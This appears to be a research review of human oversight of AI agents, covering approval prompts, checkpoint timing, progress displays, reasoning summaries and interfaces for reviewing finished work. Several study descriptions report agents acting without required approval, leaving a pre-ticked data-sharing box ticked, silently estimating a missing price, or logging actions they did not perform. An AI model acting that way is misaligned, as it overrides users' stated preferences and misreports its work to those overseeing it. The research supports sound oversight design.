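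These results show that people will accept narrower permissions and that software can enforce them, but not how people respond when the system prompts them again. Participants in Yan's study approved most of the overreaching actions that "ask" rules referred to them, and users might also approve most requests to go outside a permitted folder.

Even when permissions are limited, users need to be able to revoke them. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, Michael and Roesner found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder once they had granted it. Of the 21 research systems they reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

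### How often to ask

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, treated the timing of checks in a long task as a scheduling problem. Checking every step uses up the time the agent was meant to save, but if users check only at the end, an early mistake may have spoiled everything after it.

Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. When a result looked wrong, participants usually went back to the beginning, searched forward for the first bad step, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest. The researchers built this sequence into a model that selects checkpoints to minimize the expected total time.

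Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. Let *V*(*k*) be the shortest expected time from step *k* to the end of the task. The expected time is then:

time to confirm step *j* + P(no error) × *V*(*j*) + Σ P(first error at step *m*) × [time to find, correct and redo + *V*(*m* − 1)]

The sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. If the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the chance of no error is *p* raised to the power *j* − *i*. The algorithm starts from the last step, where a check is required, and works backwards to find the best place for each earlier check.

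A simplified calculation shows how the answer depends on reliability. Take a 16-step image-editing task with the times from one of Zhou and colleagues' simulations: 10 seconds to confirm a result, 3 seconds to inspect a step while looking for an error and 10 seconds to redo a step. An extra check after step 8 costs 10 seconds. If it reveals an error, the agent avoids redoing the last eight steps, which saves 80 seconds. If the first half is correct but the second half is not, the user can skip the first eight steps when searching, which saves 24 seconds. Ignoring second errors, the expected saving is:

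80 × (1 − *p*⁸) + 24 × *p*⁸ × (1 − *p*⁸)

When the agent gets 91% of steps right, this comes to about 48 seconds, so the extra check is well worth making. At 99%, it is about 8 seconds, which is less than the check takes. Zhou and colleagues' full model also includes only a single check, at the end, when reliability reaches 99%.

In a test of the schedule, 48 people supervised a simulated agent doing online shopping, editing images and playing a cooking game. The average time fell 13.5%, from 264.7 seconds with one check at the end to 228.9 seconds with the model's checkpoints. Participants spent more time on checks but less time searching for errors and waiting for the agent to redo its work. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks.

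The effect of intermediate checks depended heavily on where the error occurred. They reduced the time taken by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late.

The experiment probably overstates the saving in ordinary use, because the agent made an error in every run that the researchers compared. At the reliability they assumed, about a third of runs would contain no error, and an intermediate check would only slow those down. With more reliable agents, that share would be larger.

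The researchers also assume in their model that users recognise a mistake whenever they check. In their observations, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, participants approved at least 24% of harmful actions with every interface. If users miss errors, each check saves less time than the model predicts.

Finally, the model accounts only for time and leaves out harm that can't be undone. An agent with 99% accuracy on each step may need only one check when it edits an image, but if it emails the wrong person, a check afterwards comes too late. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. Most other prompts could then disappear as agents improve, leaving users more attention for those that remain.

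### When the agent acts without asking

Users often approve whatever an agent proposes, but they still seem to mind when it acts without asking. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) showed 30 people records of a user's dealings with an agent over a simulated week. In one case, the user was taking a language class and told the agent to always get confirmation before adding a review session to the calendar. The agent asked first on Day 2, but on Day 4 it added a session without asking and then reported it. The session was correct and did not conflict with anything.

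In some records, the agent kept asking for approval after the user had told it to go ahead, while others showed the opposite mistake. The outcome was correct in every case. Participants imagined themselves as the user and rated their trust from 1 to 5 at three points in the week. Average trust fell by 1.86 points when an agent that had followed the user's preference stopped following it, and rose by 1.27 points when an agent that had ignored the preference began to follow it.

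In one sequence, the agent followed the preference, broke it once and then followed it again. Trust started at 4.43 and recovered only to 3.43, although participants rated the agent's last decision about whether to ask as appropriate. One participant wrote that an agent would have to behave well for a long time after a single wrong action.

This loss of trust was at least partly warranted. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, the agent had broken its contract to ask before acting but kept its contract to schedule the session correctly. Users had good reason to trust it less to ask first, but no new reason to doubt its scheduling. A single rating of overall trust cannot show whether participants made that distinction. The study also made the agent's failure easy to notice, because the user in the record repeated the instruction the day before the agent ignored it.

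Participants usually preferred an agent that asked for approval even if its work was less complete, but only when the user had requested approval. They compared an agent that respected the user's preference but left out some details with one that did complete work but ignored the preference. They chose the first agent in 68.3% of comparisons when the user wanted to approve actions first, and in 15.0% when the user had told the agent to go ahead.

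Current models can usually follow an explicit instruction to ask for approval. In *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents seek approval, models acted without it in only 2 of 600 cases in which a written policy required it. Some models asked again after the user had already approved. Inferring a user's preferences from past interactions is harder. In Oh and colleagues' simulations, even the model that did best overall matched the user's preference only 52.4% of the time. When the user wanted the agent to go ahead, models failed to make a valid attempt in 77% of cases.

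Together with Yan's results, the study suggests that a prompt can preserve trust without improving the decision. Users want a say in whether an agent reads their private messages, and they may trust it more if it asks first. But if they then approve without considering whether the task requires those messages, the prompt has done more to maintain their trust than to protect their privacy.

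## Experiments on progress displays while the agent works

Once a user has approved a plan or a payment, the agent may work for minutes or hours before it reports back. In the meantime, the user may see status lines, live views or reasoning text. Experiments give stronger evidence that these displays change how people feel about the work than that they help people catch mistakes.

### Visible effort and perceived quality

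People tend to value a result more when they can see effort going into it. Ryan Buell and Michael Norton named this the labor illusion in 2011. According to the summary in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), visible signs of computation can make output seem better whatever its actual quality.

A progress display can raise trust in the same way without giving the user any information about whether the agent is right. Suppose the breakfast agent gets 90% of orders right and shows the line "Checking ingredient labels" during every order. Because the line appears whether or not the agent notices the bonito, the chance that this order is right is still 90%, even if the user feels more confident.

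Now suppose the display shows the ingredient lists themselves, and the user would spot a problem in half of the bad orders and in none of the good ones. If nothing looks wrong, the chance that the order is right rises to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 95%.

If something looks wrong, the user can stop the payment. A display is informative only to the extent that it looks different when the work is going badly.

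A delay can make an AI's answers seem better even when the screen shows almost nothing. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people did writing or advice tasks with a chatbot that began to answer after about 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The same model wrote the answers for all three groups, and the software held them back while a cursor pulsed. People who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated the answers as more thoughtful (6.09 and 6.11 out of 7) than people who waited 2 seconds did (5.76). Those who waited 9 seconds also found the answers more useful than those who waited 2. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing.

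Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. Tan and colleagues studied short waits for a chatbot, whereas a user who watches an agent for several minutes sees much more than a cursor. The effect could be stronger with agents, or it could fade as people learn how good the results are.

### To watch or to leave

Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 people at a large technology company, nearly all of whom used agents several times a day. Their waits ranged from 15 seconds to several minutes, and they could rarely predict how long a wait would last. Ten of the 12 said they often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions. One participant had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder.

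But participants mostly felt that watching was a waste of time. They found the traces dense and had trouble picking out the important decisions. One participant with no technical background could not evaluate the agent's work at all and said, "I basically trust it." Eleven of the 12 switched to other work during waits, and seven turned to their phones or social media, sometimes for longer than they intended.

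A rough calculation shows why watching can feel wasteful. In a later experiment by Pu and colleagues, a typical wait lasted about 75 seconds. If the agent goes wrong in 10% of runs and a person watching notices half of those errors, the person catches one error every 20 runs on average. Catching it must then save at least 20 × 75 seconds, or 25 minutes, to make up for the time spent watching. Catching an error in a web page that the agent can rebuild in two minutes wouldn't save that much time, but catching an email to the wrong client might.

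The calculation assumes that users would otherwise spend the 75 seconds well. The people in the interviews often didn't, so watching takes less useful time than the calculation suggests. But the earlier experiments on complacency found that users monitor poorly when they have turned to another task, so they will probably miss an error that appears on the screen for a few seconds.

### Updates for people who look away

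Some designers accept that users will look away, so they try to call them back when it matters. *Sidekick* (2026) tested feedback for people doing another task while an agent operated a computer. Participants rated its multichannel feedback as more helpful than the alternatives for stepping in on time. Their trust in the system and confidence in completing both tasks accurately were similar in all conditions.

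People found the display more useful without trusting the system more, which is the opposite of the labor illusion. However, the helpfulness score only measures their opinion, and they may feel better able to step in without catching more errors.

Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a side chat in the same browser tab as the agent, to give users a reason to stay while the agent works. A separate AI model reads the agent's conversation, reasoning and emerging work, and writes two kinds of short card. Decision cards show choices the agent made without being asked, such as the formula for how many dishes a party needs. Explore cards suggest directions the user might take next. Users can open a card, ask questions about it or draft their next instruction, but nothing they do in Sidecar changes the agent's work until they send it to the main chat.

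For the breakfast order, a decision card might read "chose white miso from the second shop; no ingredient list available". Some of Apple's participants had similarly asked for explanations only where the agent had made a choice.

Sixteen people tried Sidecar in an experiment, eight making short promotional videos and eight building small web tools. Each person did one task with Sidecar and another without it. The ratings in the table are medians on a scale from 1 to 7.

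| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Share of waiting time on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which the user left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Considered alternatives they would not have thought of | 4 | 6 |
| Felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5 |
| Understood what the AI was doing | 4.5 | 5 |
| Noticed choices the AI made unasked | 5 | 6 |

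The three ratings in the middle of the table changed significantly, but the last two, which matter most for oversight, did not. The experiment therefore gives no firm evidence that people understood the agent better, though with only 16 participants it could easily have missed a real improvement.

The drop in time away also needs careful interpretation, because Sidecar is in the agent's tab and the time people spent chatting with it counts as time on the task. Many participants said they paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code in the main chat.

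The interviews afterwards were more encouraging. Six participants said Sidecar had helped them notice an unwanted decision while the agent was still working. One of them realised which game the agent was building and stepped in. When the same person worked without Sidecar, they understood what the agent was doing only once they saw the finished interface.

The cards helped, but the median rating for mental demand doubled. Participants enjoyed thinking about their own project, but they also had to work out how each suggestion related to what the agent was doing. One designer with no coding background received cards about an algorithm when they wanted to know where the agent had found its fonts and spacing. Five participants said they were interested partly because the cards were new, so it is unclear whether people would still read them after a month.

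### Supervising an agent on manipulative web pages

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern for supervisors to catch. A dark pattern is a design that misleads or pressures people into a choice they might not otherwise make. Examples include a pre-ticked box that shares personal data, a confusingly worded question and an extra item that appears in the shopping cart.

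Each of 22 participants did eight of the tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent, on the other eight. The interface showed the agent's plan as text next to a recording of the browser, which participants could pause. Letting the recording continue counted as approval, and skipping ahead counted as disagreement.

Tang and colleagues write that people were less likely to fall for the trick in 14 of the 16 tasks when they supervised the agent, but their results by task show an improvement in only 10. In four others, everyone avoided the trick under both conditions, and in the remaining two, people did worse as supervisors. In one of those two, a page made creating an account look compulsory, and 25% of supervisors avoided the trick, compared with 40% of people working alone.

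It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the supervisors. In an earlier phase, Operator used the same sites with nobody watching. It avoided the trick in 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. The table averages the published avoidance rates for each group of tasks, weighting every task equally.

| | Working alone | Supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 11 tasks in which Operator had avoided the trick | 90% | 98% |
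| 5 tasks in which Operator had stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |
| All 16 tasks | 72% | 85% |

If the recordings showed the same behaviour, a supervisor who did nothing would have avoided the trick in the 11 tasks. The other five were the real test of supervision, and people still fell for nearly half of those tricks. They did better than people working alone, perhaps partly because they could see from a request for confirmation where to look. Someone who refused every request would have avoided all five tricks but left the tasks unfinished.

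Supervisors often ended a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and not because they had spotted the trick. This caution worked because every site in the study contained a trick, but for the same reason the study cannot show how often such caution would end tasks that were going well.

People also noticed manipulation less often when they supervised the agent. They reported seeing none in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several had looked only at the product the agent selected. One said, "I did not even see other ones." A live view draws attention to where the agent is working, so users may miss a better product elsewhere on the page.

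The two panels made this harder. Eight participants described switching back and forth between the text and the browser, and they often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. One thought it had picked the cheapest product, but the interface didn't show the reason. Tang and colleagues suggest putting the explanation on the web page itself, as highlights next to the relevant item, but they have not tested this.

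Showing more of the agents' reasoning would have exposed only some of the tricks. Tang and colleagues tested six agents on the 16 sites, and none explicitly recognised more than six tricks in its reasoning. Agents did not always act on the tricks they mentioned. Two models noted that the box for sharing information was already ticked but left it ticked. A supervisor who read that line in time could have unticked the box.

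### Reading the model's reasoning

Many interfaces show a model's reasoning, in full or as a summary, while the user waits. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) tested how this text affects readers. In the study, 559 people solved ten problems styled after a law school admission test with an AI's help. The researchers chose problems that the AI got right only half the time. One group saw just the AI's answer, another saw the answer with a summary of the reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning and then had to press a button to see the answer.

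| | Answer only | Summary | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Brier score | 0.289 | 0.296 | 0.342 |

The cleanest comparison is between the answer alone and the summary, because GPT-5 produced both. The summary significantly raised trust but did not help people solve more problems. It did not make the model more trustworthy, so by Jacovi and colleagues' test the extra trust was unwarranted.

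People who saw the full reasoning solved fewer problems but thought they had done just as well. They overestimated their score by 2.44 problems, compared with 1.74 for people who saw only the answer. This result has two other possible explanations. First, the full reasoning came from a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, because GPT-5's full reasoning isn't available. The two models scored equally on the chosen problems, but one may have written less clearly. Second, the hidden answer changed how people worked.

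All three groups were poor at judging whether their own answers were correct. Always stating 50% confidence would have given a better Brier score (0.25) than any group's average. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that interfaces should ask people for their own reasoning before showing the model's. This approach resembles the cognitive forcing designs in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment and is just as hard to apply to agents.

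Results for full reasoning were more favourable in a smaller experiment. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked five groups of 25 high school graduates to judge an AI's answers to hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew some of the science but generally could not solve the problems. Each saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and could earn $0.25 for each correct judgment. The *d′* values are calculated from the published acceptance rates.

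| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 0.16 |
| Full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that only the arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The full reasoning improved it about as much, and overall accuracy was 60.4% in both groups. The full reasoning helped people accept right answers, while the arguments for and against also led them to accept fewer wrong ones. That drop, from 54% to 47%, could easily be chance, because each rate comes from only about 100 judgments. If it is real, the arguments for and against would be better for high-stakes approvals such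 as bank transfers.

The full reasoning may have helped because it was sometimes muddled, which could warn participants that the answer might be wrong. When participants found the reasoning unhelpful, they correctly judged 67% of the answers and accepted only 36%. When they found it helpful, they correctly judged 56% and accepted 87%. However, people who already doubted an answer may also have been quicker to call the reasoning unhelpful.

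If so, tidying up the text could remove the warning. A different model wrote the one-sided arguments after seeing the first model's answer, so the arguments could not describe how the first model had reached it. Yet participants rated them as helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 57% for the actual reasoning text. Participants who read these arguments also accepted the most wrong answers.

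Participants had different tasks in the two experiments, which may explain why full reasoning hurt people in one and helped in the other. Fernandes and colleagues' participants had to solve the problems themselves, so reading a long text could distract them from their own thinking. Palod and colleagues' participants only had to judge an answer that most of them could not work out. A user supervising an agent is usually more like the second group. But neither experiment put participants under pressure to stop an action before it happened.

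Raw reasoning is also hard to read. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) described it as too long, repetitive and badly structured, and they had trouble following it when the model corrected itself or changed direction. Some checked its steps by searching the web, which takes longer than a live display allows. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated the raw text of DeepSeek's R1 model least comprehensible and most mentally demanding, and they found summaries easier. Making a display easy to read is a reasonable goal, but in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment the easier text raised trust without improving participants' answers.

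Live reasoning text may also come too late for a user to redirect the model, because the choice it describes may already be settled. *Reasoning Theater* reports that researchers could often work out a model's final answer from its internal activity long before the written reasoning reached it, especially on simple questions.

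## Experiments on reviewing finished work

Users who review finished work have time to open the pages the agent visited, compare the result with the request and redo a step by hand, because the agent is no longer acting. Participants in three Microsoft Research studies still missed many of an agent's errors, and a redesigned interface made them more confident without helping them catch more wrong answers. Some other displays worked better, mostly by giving people something to check the work against.

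### Checking an ordinary trace

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check the work of Magentic-UI, a system whose agent browses the web, runs code and handles files. One side of the screen shows a text trace with the request, the planned steps, a line for each action and a summary of each group of actions. The other side shows a live view of the browser and a series of screenshots. An icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. The answer appears at the end. Users can edit the plan, take over the browser and run several tasks at once. The agent needs their approval for irreversible actions.

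In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at the same time. One was to calculate how much a family with two adults and children aged five and two would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times a year.

Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment. The researchers accepted default choices like this one unless a participant had asked for something else, so a stricter standard might have counted more answers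 as wrong.

The other tasks went better. Five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers failed, as did one of nine attempts to put a pizza in a shopping cart. In the failed pizza order, the participant read and believed a log entry recording that the agent had added three items, but the cart contained only two. Reading the log more carefully would not have helped.

Participants found the text and screenshots long and repetitive, especially when they returned to a task after working on another. Many looked mainly at the final answer and opened the trace only if something seemed off. This approach works for an absurd total but can miss an estimated ticket price, which looks as ordinary as a real one. One participant noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

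The researchers chose tasks that tended to cause trouble, so these failure rates don't describe agents in general. Participants also disagreed about what counted as an error. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes but thought that was good enough. The aquarium's prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed each wanted a different calculation.

### Summaries by process and by requirement

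Long traces are tiring to read, and a summary is the obvious remedy. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three kinds of summary with 12 participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study. Participants imagined returning to a finished task and decided whether the agent's answer was right.

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order, with links to screenshots.
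- The citation summary justified the answer in a short text, with links from names and actions to the supporting screenshots.
- The specification listed the requirements that a right answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. Below it was a list of assumptions the agent had made, such as that a family buying a museum membership did not want to bring guests.

The full trace was always available as well. Each participant judged two wrong answers and one right answer with each summary. They could also say that they had too little information, which the researchers counted as correct for some of the tasks.

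| | Flowchart | Citations | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on wrong answers | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Accuracy on right answers | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per task | 390 s | 390 s | 525 s |
| Times participants turned to the full trace | 4 | 2 | 8 |

The percentages in the first row correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23. A gap of six judgments could be due to chance. Each kind of summary was also tested on its own set of tasks, so the flowchart may have had harder ones. People spent longest on the specification, which could explain some of its advantage.

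Participants who accepted a wrong answer most often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. Others cited the mere presence of evidence, and one accepted a wrong answer because the summary showed support for every criterion they could think of.

But participants also disliked losing sight of the process. One found that the specification broke up the context, and participants consulted the full trace more often with it than with the other summaries. Eight participants ranked the displays by how well they supported checking, and the full Magentic-UI trace ranked first on average. Participants in the first study had overlooked the estimated ticket price when using that display.

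### Why a reasonable process persuades

From a summary of steps, users can judge whether the agent's approach was sensible, but not whether it carried out each step correctly. For the breakfast order, the right steps were to choose a menu, find a shop, check that the products were vegetarian and pay. A summary would list these same steps even if the agent had missed the bonito in the miso paste.

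A user can check an agent's work against outside facts when the agent shows its requirements, assumptions or alternatives. For example, the requirement "all products are vegetarian" can link to each product's ingredient list. If the agent states the assumption "Treated products as vegetarian unless the shop listed them under meat or fish", the user knows where to look, and someone who knows about miso might see the problem at once. A list of alternatives could include a second paste with a vegetarian label, and the user could then ask why the agent hadn't chosen it.

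People readily take a tick beside a requirement as proof that it was met, though the tick is only another claim and gives them no way to test it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which users took fluent writing or the presence of citations as a mark of accuracy. It also describes a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do.

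### Requirements and assumptions linked to the trace

For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that kept the Magentic-UI trace but added requirements and assumptions below it. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking one scrolled to and highlighted the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace, and half of each set were wrong. Participants could use a web browser freely and had about five minutes per task.

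The paper gives averages, from which it is possible to work out the counts in the first two rows of the table.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per task | 233 s | 221 s |
| Time when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
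| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Accuracy rose slightly, but only because people accepted two more right answers. They missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface.

The researchers report their results as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. They treat 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The effect on accuracy was 0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.52 (a moderate loss) to 0.94 (a large gain). People rejected wrong answers faster with the new interface (*g* = −0.65), but the interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes no change. The clearest effect was that people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new interface (*g* = 0.85), although this interval is also wide, from 0.01 to 1.88.

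With the ordinary trace, people were 1.4 points less confident about the wrong answers they accepted than about the right ones, so a cautious user could have found some of the errors by rechecking the answers they felt unsure about. With the new interface, that difference disappeared, and users could no longer rely on their confidence to decide which answers to recheck.

The researchers suspect that the green ticks may be part of the reason. They wrote the requirements, ticks and highlights by hand and followed the agent's account even when it was false, so participants saw a tick whenever the trace wrongly described a requirement as met. An automatic version could repeat the agent's false claims and would probably add mistakes of its own. A separate checker that consulted the web page instead of the trace might remove some of the false ticks, but the study did not include one.

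Participants tended to check whatever was easy to check. Many went over the arithmetic or confirmed that a screenshot matched the text, but missed an error elsewhere in the work. Several wondered whether the agent had overlooked a better source. One said they could verify individual facts but had no way to check that the search was complete.

Two features of the experiment may have hidden a benefit. Many participants redid the task in the browser, which could have evened out the results, and several said they would not do so in everyday life. Every task also had a fixed right answer from a benchmark, so participants had no preferences of their own that an assumption could contradict. Three participants disagreed with the agent's assumptions and would have changed them if the task had been theirs. An assumption list probably helps most in such cases, but this experiment could not measure that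 because its answers were predetermined.

Asking users to identify the assumptions themselves demands more of them. Ghosh and colleagues had people rate whether a plan and the draft based on it were ready to use, before and after a reflection exercise. Those who had to identify an assumption changed their rating more often than those who only clicked "Proceed". The difference was no longer significant after adjusting for differences between people and tasks, and the changed ratings were not necessarily better.

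### Reopening the pages the agent used

A highlighted screenshot shows what the agent saw, but the user cannot change a filter on it to see what happens. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, built a tool that reopens the actual web pages. They first reviewed 96 finished runs by hand and found that an agent took about 12 steps per task, only three of which were needed to check the answer. The rest were dead ends, failed clicks and loading pages.

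HANSEL uses a language model to pick out the pages that matter. It then reopens them as live pages with the agent's search terms and filters in place, and highlights the relevant parts. In one task, the user wanted the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent had searched in Highland Park, a different city. The reopened page showed the location, and the user could correct it there and see the new results.

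Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of them wrong. They used HANSEL for four answers and ordinary links to the sources for the other four. They could see the step-by-step trace for all eight. Participants had to submit the right answer, which is harder than saying that the agent's answer is wrong.

| | Source links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result when the agent was right | 89% | 96% |
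| Correct result when the agent was wrong | 61% | 68% |
| Average time when the result was correct | 168 s | 130 s |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

HANSEL saved time. When people had source links, they often retraced the agent's steps in their own browser, and some ignored its answer and redid the whole task. With HANSEL, they finished half of their successful checks without leaving the tool.

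The difference in accuracy was not significant. On the wrong answers, it was 19 correct results out of 28 instead of 17. But confidence rose by more than a point. Some of that increase may be justified, since the actual page is better evidence than a link. But Zhang and colleagues also observed people who checked only whether the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were correct. Users who check this way can treat even a live page as a sign that the process was reasonable.

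Showing users only selected pages also risks hiding an error. HANSEL's model found 86% of the pages that the researchers had marked as evidence, and the error may be on a page it missed. An empty display can still be useful, because it gives the user a good reason to check the answer. In one run outside the user study, an agent relied on its general knowledge to name the wheelchair-accessible bar nearest to a museum, so HANSEL would have had no evidence pages to show.

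### A graph of where the data went

The flowchart did worst among the Microsoft summaries, but a different kind of diagram has helped people find errors. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built Trace2Flow, a tool that turns a finished run into a graph. Each box is an operation, such as reading a file or classifying a review, and the connections show which later operations used its results. Users can open a box to see its inputs and outputs, and can rerun that step.

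Twenty regular users of agents reviewed office tasks in 46 sessions. They had the graph in half of the sessions and only a chat window with a progress checklist and the agent's final output in the other half. They correctly judged that the task had gone wrong in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and in 7 of 23 without it. The difference was statistically significant.

| What went wrong | Noticed without the graph | Noticed with the graph |
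|---|---|---|
| The prompt mixed up which articles should go to Slack and which to a spreadsheet | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The prompt left out a separate sheet for non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent read the old customer reviews but did not use them to filter out duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| The agent counted a fictional place on a CV as being in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

The graph helped most when its shape conflicted with the task. In one case, the instructions called for three sheets, but only two branches of the graph wrote to a sheet. One participant noticed the error by reasoning that there should be a third branch. The graph helped little when the agent got a fact about a place wrong, because that kind of error does not change the graph's shape. This may explain why the Microsoft flowchart did so poorly. It showed the agent's actions and their order, but most of the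 tasks it was tested on depended on facts that the agent had got wrong or never found.

Every run in the study contained an error, a serious limitation because the study cannot show how often the graph would lead to false alarms. If the graph had only made people more suspicious, it should have helped about equally with all four errors. It helped more with some than others, which suggests that people did get information from it, although each figure comes from only five or six sessions.

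Wu and colleagues also recorded how people checked the agent's work. Those who looked only at the final output were right in 1 of 10 sessions. One of them had seen three CVs in the folder and three entries in the spreadsheet, and concluded that the agent had done its job. Those who looked only at the graph were right in 0 of 2 sessions. People who compared sources with each other, such as the prompt with the output, were right in 17 of 23 sessions. Careful people may be more likely both to compare sources and to find errors, so the comparison may not fully explain the better results. Still, comparing sources should help if errors show up as conflicts between them.

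### Showing what the agent could have done instead

An agent's answer can be accurate but rest on an assumption that is wrong for the user. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) describes a teacher who has an agent look up the price of an aquarium visit for 50 children. The teacher checks the price against the website and buys the tickets, but has to pay a surcharge on arrival because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state. Checking the agent's steps could not have revealed the problem, because none of them was false. The teacher needed to know that there was a different price for children from out of state.

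An Agentic Path Map shows several routes the agent could have taken and the result of each, whereas a decision card shown during a run does not show where the other choices would lead. Unlike a clarifying question, the map does not interrupt the work.

The researchers tested the idea on data analysis, where analysts must decide which statistical model to use, which other factors to take into account, and so on. Different defensible choices can lead to opposite conclusions. The study used two questions of this kind: whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and what decides fights between groups of capuchin monkeys. For each question, the researchers had nine analyses based on choices that experts had judged defensible, with results ranging from negative to positive.

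The 48 participants knew some statistics but were not experts. For one question they saw a single analysis, always the one with the highest or lowest result. For the other they saw either three analyses or all nine, in a table that listed the choices behind each result. Before and after seeing the analyses, they stated what they believed the true relationship was and how sure they were.

The main measure was the weight of advice:

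weight = (final belief − initial belief) / (displayed result − initial belief)

Someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and ends at 6 has given the result a weight of 0.6. A weight of 0 means ignoring the result, and a weight of 1 means adopting it completely.

Participants gave extreme results about 0.28 less weight when they saw alternatives (standardised effect −0.63, interval −0.99 to −0.24). Their final beliefs were also closer to the median of the nine results (−0.38, interval −0.76 to 0.00). The researchers departed from their preregistered plan by dropping some implausible weights.

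The researchers also expected people who saw conflicting results to become less certain and give a wider range of plausible values, but the range barely widened (0.09, interval −0.23 to 0.39). People moved their best guess towards the middle but remained about as sure of it as people who had seen a single result. This is a weakness, because people should be less sure when nine defensible analyses disagree even about the direction of an effect. The median can also be wrong, so a belief close to it is not necessarily correct.

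Participants in the study also seldom thought of alternatives on their own. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific change to the analysis. So if a display lists only the agent's choices, most people, or at least most novices, will not imagine others. This may be another reason the assumption lists in the Microsoft interface had so little effect on accuracy.

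Seeing nine analyses instead of three lowered the weight on extreme results a little further (−0.20), but the interval runs from −0.74 to 0.34. The other differences between the two versions were just as uncertain, so three analyses may be enough, though the study cannot establish this. The three also happened to be the lowest, median and highest of the nine. An agent that ran only three analyses could not know which ones would span the range, so showing three saves the user time but may not reduce the computation needed.

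Experts supplied the choices for all of these analyses. An agent that chose its own alternatives might leave out the one that mattered to the user, or add several that no expert would defend. Although it could safely look up both aquarium prices, it could not buy both sets of tickets to see which was right.

### What a better review costs

People spent about 138 seconds longer on the results when they saw alternatives, and they reported more mental effort. Some of that effort came from the complexity of the display rather than the analysis. There was weaker evidence that they also put in more of the effort that leads to learning. Two thirds still preferred the version with alternatives. Two extra minutes are easy to justify for an analysis that will guide a policy, but not for every choice in a grocery order.

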